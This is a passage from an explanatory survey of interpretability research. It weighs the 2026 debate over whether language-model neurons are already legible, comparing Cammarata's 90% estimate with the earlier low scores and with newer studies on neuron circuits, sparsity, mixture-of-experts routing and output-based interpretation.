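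The neuron and SAE scores use ImageNet's classes as their list of concepts, so, like class selectivity, they can miss units that are easy to describe. Zhang did not ask people to interpret any of the neurons, features or circuits, so the study can't rule out that pruning made some of them easier to understand in ways these scores miss.

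## The dispute over whether neurons are already clean

Sparse training and pruning both change a network in the hope of making it easier to read. In October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that such changes are mostly unnecessary because the neurons of ordinary networks are already legible. Scores from three years earlier had suggested that these neurons were not legible.

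In 2023, Bricken and colleagues rated neurons from a one-layer transformer on a scale from 0 to 14 and considered scores above 8 quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The same year, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2 and scored how well the descriptions predicted the neurons' activations (*Language models can explain neurons in language models*). Cammarata says that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure. By the stricter count in OpenAI's announcement, a little over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, or about 0.3%, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8.

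Cammarata now puts the figure for a modern language model at roughly 90%. This large change could come from differences in the networks, in the tools for reading them, or in what counts as an interpretable neuron.

### The cat-and-car neuron again

Cammarata's argument starts with InceptionV1, the image network with the neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars have in common. Under this interpretation, the neuron detects one thing instead of two, although the network itself hasn't changed. If the interpretation is right, other V-shaped objects should also activate the neuron, whereas if only cats and cars activate it, "V shape" is just a label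 for those two categories.

Cammarata also reinterprets a circuit that he and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread over several unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network stored the car in a combination of neurons for later neurons to read, and this became the standard picture of superposition. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and says he knows of no other published circuit of the same kind. This is better evidence than the V shape because it concerns what the network uses rather than what an observer finds similar.

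The original InceptionV1 had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. In the most informative experiment, Cammarata trained a version with ordinary architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and found 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. So a shortage of neurons can't be the only reason the original layer was hard to interpret.

Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader categories. For example, a small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one might have separate neurons for each kind. If networks mix unrelated things when they run out of neurons, the small versions should have had more arbitrary mixtures instead.

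These results depend on Cammarata's judgement of what is easy to interpret, and they seem to conflict with the larger study by Zimmermann and colleagues, in which GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1) had the highest average readability of 835 networks. Both findings can be true, since Zimmermann and colleagues averaged over many layers and tested only whether readers could recognise a unit's extreme images. But the apparent conflict is a reason to run their task on the retrained network, with readers who have no stake in the result.

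Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixed neurons by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron adds new responses related to its existing ones. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its responses were unrelated.

People can connect almost any two ideas in a few steps, so a plausible chain linking a neuron's responses is weak evidence by itself. Following the neuron through training is a stronger test, because the explanation also predicts the order in which the responses appear. Another useful control would be to mix responses from different neurons and see how often a judge still finds a chain.

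Even if the explanation is right, the trained neuron still responds to several things, so ablating it to remove its response to "iy" will also remove its response to "do it yourself".

### Two poles for each neuron

The 90% estimate comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, and it counts poles instead of neurons. Many recent language models use gated neurons, whose activation is the product of two numbers:

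a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x),

where x is the layer's input, and g and u are two sets of weights. SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU that leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. If g · x is 3, the gate is open and SiLU returns about 2.9. The activation is then about 5.7 if u · x is 2, and about −5.7 if u · x is −2. A gated neuron can therefore be strongly active in two opposite ways, and Cammarata treats each sign as a separate pole.

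Counting a neuron's positive and negative poles separately is reasonable, because the two signs push the model's output in opposite directions, but it is more lenient than counting whole neurons. A neuron that is positive on cats and negative on cars has two clean poles. If 90% of poles had one main job and a neuron's two poles were independent, only 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole, and those neurons could still have two jobs in total.

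Of the remaining poles, Cammarata estimates that about 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole with one main job can also have small related offshoots. Cammarata says these numbers depend on the cut-off for weak activations, the layer's depth and what counts as "one thing", for example whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one or two.

The cut-off matters because weak activations tend to be broader. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic whose weak activations include other voyages and steam engines. An automated tool also listed some "unrelated jobs" for this neuron, but many of these were places where the next word was "boat". The tool used only the preceding text, so it misclassified these predictions as unrelated responses. In small samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of poles were not arbitrary mixtures when only strong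 activations were counted.

Cammarata doesn't think a single score is very important, but included one because early reviewers wanted at least a rough number. It is an informed estimate, and a different rule for offshoots could change it considerably.

### Testing the strong activations

Tigges and colleagues, who include Cammarata, published more systematic tests in November 2026. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in such a model has many groups of neurons, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token.

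The researchers first tested whether weak activations matter. On each forward pass, they ablated the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts, leaving 320 of 4,096 neurons per layer. This raised the model's prediction error by 2.9%. They also found that neurons have most of their effect when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

This partly answers an objection to interpreting units from their strongest examples. In image networks, people who could recognise a unit's extreme images often failed on milder ones. If the milder activations hardly affect the output, a description that leaves them out may still cover most of what the network uses, although it would be a poor description of everything the neuron responds to.

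To see what each neuron does, Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output across many contexts, and grouped similar patterns into modes. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Exceptions included a Colorado neuron with a rare tornado mode, and the researchers say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

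Modes depend less on an observer's idea of a concept, because a neuron can work the same way on two texts that look unrelated. But someone still has to decide how similar two patterns must be to count as one mode, and a loose enough rule would give every neuron a single mode.

Random-direction baselines address this problem, much as Bau and colleagues' rotation did for AlexNet. If the same procedure gave equally few modes for random mixtures of a layer's neurons, the low count would come from the grouping or the text.

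The sparsity result needs a similar comparison. Mixing thousands of neurons at random tends to produce activations that follow a bell curve. The 7.8% of values largest in magnitude on a bell curve account for about 38% of the sum of squares, so this kind of ablation would preserve a substantial part of a layer even with arbitrary axes.

Neurons can do better than random directions and still not be the best choice. AlexNet's neurons easily beat random directions, but *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that the network's principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most, did better than its neurons on both completeness and interpretability.

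### Predicting a neuron from its description

Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them. Using a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

Telling passages that activate the neuron from random text is fairly easy, because most random text has nothing to do with the neuron. Passages on the same topic that don't activate it would be a harder test. A description could also pass the test and still be a poor way to find passages that activate the neuron. Suppose the neuron is strongly active in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time on both active and inactive passages. In 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 of the 100 active ones and wrongly flag 4,995 others, so fewer than 2% of the flagged passages would be correct.

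The simulation test is more demanding. The judge predicted the neuron's activation token by token, and the researchers replaced the real activations with these predictions. In the high-activation range, this reversed 73% of the reversible damage from ablating the neuron. If ablation raised the error by 100 units and at most 80 could be removed, a score of 73% would mean removing about 58.

Unlike an ordinary auto-interpretability score, this score gives more weight to activations that matter to the output. The description still only has to predict when and how strongly the neuron activates, because the network's own weights determine how that activation affects the rest of the computation.

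The agents also wrote passages that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture what causes the strongest activations, because a description that merely fitted the observed examples would give little help in writing passages that produce stronger ones.

### Circuits made of neurons

In January 2026, before Cammarata's essay, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already questioned the belief that neurons are a bad basis for circuits. They used subject–verb agreement, where Llama 3.1 8B has to continue "The parents" with "are" and not "is". They measured the model's preference for the correct verb with everything outside a circuit frozen at its average:

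faithfulness = (circuit's preference − baseline) ÷ (full model's preference − baseline).

The baseline is the preference with every node frozen. Completeness uses the same formula as faithfulness, but with the circuit frozen and the rest of the model intact, so a perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness. Suppose the full model's preference is 5 and the baseline is 1. If the preference is 4.8 with only the circuit intact and 1.2 with only the circuit frozen, the circuit scores 0.95 on faithfulness and 0.05 on completeness.

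About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores on both measures. These results matched those of circuits built from SAE features. Two changes in method eliminated the gap between the neuron circuits and the SAE circuits.

The larger change was to study the neurons' activations instead of the MLP layer's output, which earlier comparisons had often used. The output is a vector in residual-stream coordinates, and a single active neuron usually adds a vector with thousands of non-zero coordinates to it, so a simple computation looks spread out. Using the activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The researchers think this is because the activation function gives the neurons a privileged basis, which the output lacks.

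The other change was a better way to choose neurons, called RelP. It holds the non-linear parts of the network fixed at their values on the current input, so the researchers could estimate each neuron's contribution in one backward pass. They still tested the chosen neurons in the original network.

They also asked Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The circuit had 257 neurons. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way. For instance, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. Across 50 such questions, steering one "say a capital" neuron could usually change the answer from the capital to the state.

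The 23 neurons are a favourable sample because the researchers chose them partly for having descriptions that made sense. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, did not choose tasks in advance. They estimated which neurons in Llama 3.1 8B contributed most to the next token for each of ten million prompts, then looked for groups of neurons that kept appearing together. They tested these "communities" on another ten million prompts.

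One community has six neurons in six layers and makes the word after "an" start with a vowel. The researchers measured changes in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is 0 if the probabilities stay the same. Ablating the six neurons gave a median of 4.99, while ablating six random neurons usually gave almost 0. When the researchers ablated all 86,016 neurons in those layers except the six and four others that are important on many kinds of prompt, the divergence was only 0.053.

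Ablating any one of these neurons does almost nothing, but ablating several can change the network's output. Testing them one at a time would therefore have missed the group's effect.

The communities explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of the new prompts, and of at least twelve layers on 3.3%. The other prompts may need computations that involve many neurons, or the search may have missed some communities. Either way, a model can have thousands of small, reusable groups of neurons that researchers can't yet use to explain most of its computation.

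### Judging neurons by their output

Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, judged neurons by what they add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. They interpreted each neuron's fixed output vector, w, with the J-lens, which comes from a technique in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026).

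The J-lens measures how a small change in the residual stream at one layer usually affects the final layer. Averaging this over many texts gives a matrix J. If U is the matrix that turns the final state into a score for each token, the neuron's effect on the tokens is approximately

token scores = U J w.

For example, if "John" and "Johnny" have the highest scores, the neuron probably promotes the name John. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the sampled cases.

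This is a different claim from the one that researchers rejected in 2023. The neuron that adds "John" for both the Gospel author and John the Ripper counts as clean in this study because it has one output, but its inputs are unrelated, so a rater who saw only the passages that activate it might find no pattern. The figure also covers only concepts that the J-lens can express in tokens. A part of w that affected later attention without favouring any particular word could be hard to detect this way.

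Shone and Dunlap also tested their interpretations of neurons by intervening on the model. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these generally represented concepts related to the fact. So a fact can be spread over many neurons that are each readable.

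In their companion study, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons for practical tasks based on both what activates them and what they add. Without any training, these neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered the model about as well as trained methods did. A neuron can be useful in these ways whether or not it has exactly one meaning, and for some purposes its usefulness may matter more.

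### Larger models need more neurons

Tigges and colleagues got their sparsity result from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended it to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The study fixed the allowed rise in prediction error at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token.

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed rose about twentyfold. The same thing happened in every family of dense models, which have no router and can use all their neurons on every token.

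| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

A lower share means the larger model is sparser, but a person following one prediction has more neurons to read. Part of this increase may come from the error limit. Larger models usually have lower error, so 2.9% of that error is a smaller absolute amount and harder to stay within.

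The numbers seem to conflict with Arora and colleagues' circuits of 100 or 200 neurons, but the two tests had different requirements. Arora and colleagues' circuits had to reproduce only the model's preference between two verb forms, with the other neurons fixed at their averages. inneratom-ai set the other neurons to zero and required the remaining ones to preserve nearly all of the model's ability to predict text. A network can choose between two verb forms with 200 neurons and still need hundreds of thousands to predict a token well.

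None of this directly contradicts the 90% estimate, which is about how many functions each neuron has. A model could need 286,000 neurons for one token, and each could still have an accurate one-line description. But with that many neurons, the whole prediction may be hard to understand even if each one is legible.

### Sorting by the router

Tigges and colleagues' figure of 92.2% also leaves out the model's shared expert, a group of neurons active on every token. inneratom-ai found that the same rule keeps about 18% of the model's active neurons once the shared expert is included. Ranking all the neurons together reduces this to 12%, which is still sparse but less so than Tigges and colleagues' 7.8%.

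The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. Suppose a neuron responds to both "bank" and "jazz", but the router sends the neuron's expert only text about money. Judged only by the tokens that reach it, the neuron will seem to respond only to "bank". In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups with groups from k-means clustering, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent cleanness in those models therefore came from sorting the tokens into groups.

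inneratom-ai hasn't run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself. And the router is part of the network, so its sorting is real. "Active on 'bank' when the router chooses this expert" can be a faithful description, provided that it includes the condition.

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Lee and Wermter (2026) found that neurons in experts were consistently less polysemantic than those in dense models, and that the difference grew as the router chose fewer experts. They conclude that sparsity pushes neurons towards single meanings. Some of the difference could come from the sorting that inneratom-ai describes, unless the comparison gives dense neurons similarly sorted text. But routing can't explain Cammarata's estimate, because Qwen3-32B is a dense model, and Cammarata reports roughly similar results for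 both kinds of model.

### Other texts and other critics

Descriptions may also work only on the kind of text used to produce them. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that one reason to study a model's internals is to anticipate its behaviour in new situations. It proposes testing the descriptions on gibberish, unusual tokens that cause strange behaviour, system prompts, attempts to get round a model's safety training, and patterns that the model must learn from the prompt.

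The concern is reasonable, since many weights in Pythia looked interpretable on one sample of text but not on another. Tigges and colleagues' agents partly address it by writing passages that are new to the model, but they wrote those passages to fit the neuron descriptions. Text that activates a neuron for a reason missing from its description would be more informative.

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports three other criticisms, all from October, before Tigges and colleagues published their tests. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and made the hard problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that it misleads the public about the state of the field, and estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Neel Nanda of Google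 DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall state of interpretability.

Potts's criticism has been less fair since November, because there are now measurements to argue about. Hilton's is harder to answer with scores for single neurons, because someone could know what every neuron responds to and still not know how thousands of them together produce an answer. Cammarata accepts that some readers have taken the claims too far and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

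### What counts as one concept

The disagreement about single neurons is partly over the word "concept". *Understanding AI from the Inside* still takes the older view that superposition makes many neurons polysemantic. Its example of a straightforward neuron is active on the word "blue", is close to zero otherwise, and can push the model's output towards or away from blue things. The "John" neuron would meet the condition on output but not the one on input.

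The survey also allows that some concepts may have no natural description in human terms. A neuron might then detect a single thing that the network uses but look like an arbitrary mixture to every reader. Readers can also make the opposite mistake, because a broad enough description can make several things sound like one.

A neuron can have a high auto-interpretability score and still respond to very different kinds of text. *DUNE* (2026) splits single neurons of a small Gemma model into subunits with more specific patterns. One neuron with a score of 0.93 responded to both mathematical notation and everyday prose, and the method divided it into 24 subunits. Whether that neuron has one function or many depends on how finely one divides its responses, and a method designed to split neurons will tend to find more parts.

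### Networks, tools or definitions

The studies differ in what they count and in what they accept as success, so their figures don't belong on one scale.

| Study | What it judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | Neurons of a one-layer model, on a 14-point rubric | Median of 0 |
| Bills and colleagues, 2023 | Neurons of GPT-2, by their descriptions | About 1.7% interpretable |
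| Cammarata, 2026 | Poles in Qwen3-32B, allowing related offshoots | About 90% with one main job |
| Tigges and colleagues, 2026 | Descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, against random text | 95% accuracy |
| Shone and Dunlap, 2026 | What neurons add to the output | Two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer |

The networks have changed. The retrained InceptionV1 is the best evidence that architecture can make neurons more legible, because its size and training data stayed the same. For language models, OpenAI reported in 2023 that training with different activation functions improved explanation scores. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated neurons and mixtures of experts have since made MLP layers sparser, but they did not test this possible explanation.

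The tools have also changed. OpenAI found that scores rose when a more capable model wrote the explanations, but that GPT-4 still did worse than people. Agents can now run experiments on a neuron before describing it. Arora and colleagues compared old and new methods on the same Llama network and tasks, so their work is the clearest case of an improvement that came from method alone.

The change in definition probably accounts for much of the rise from 1.7% to 90%, though we can't tell how much from these figures. The 2023 project scored whole neurons by how well a description predicted their activations. Cammarata scores each pole separately, gives most weight to strong activations and allows offshoots that have an understandable connection to the main function. Each choice has good arguments behind it, especially if weak activations have little effect on the output, but each choice also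 raises the score without any change in the network.

inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test the 90% estimate. Labelling GPT-2's neurons by the same rules would help to separate the causes. If GPT-2 also scored close to 90%, better networks could not explain most of the rise. If it scored far lower with the same tools and definitions, the networks themselves must have become more legible.
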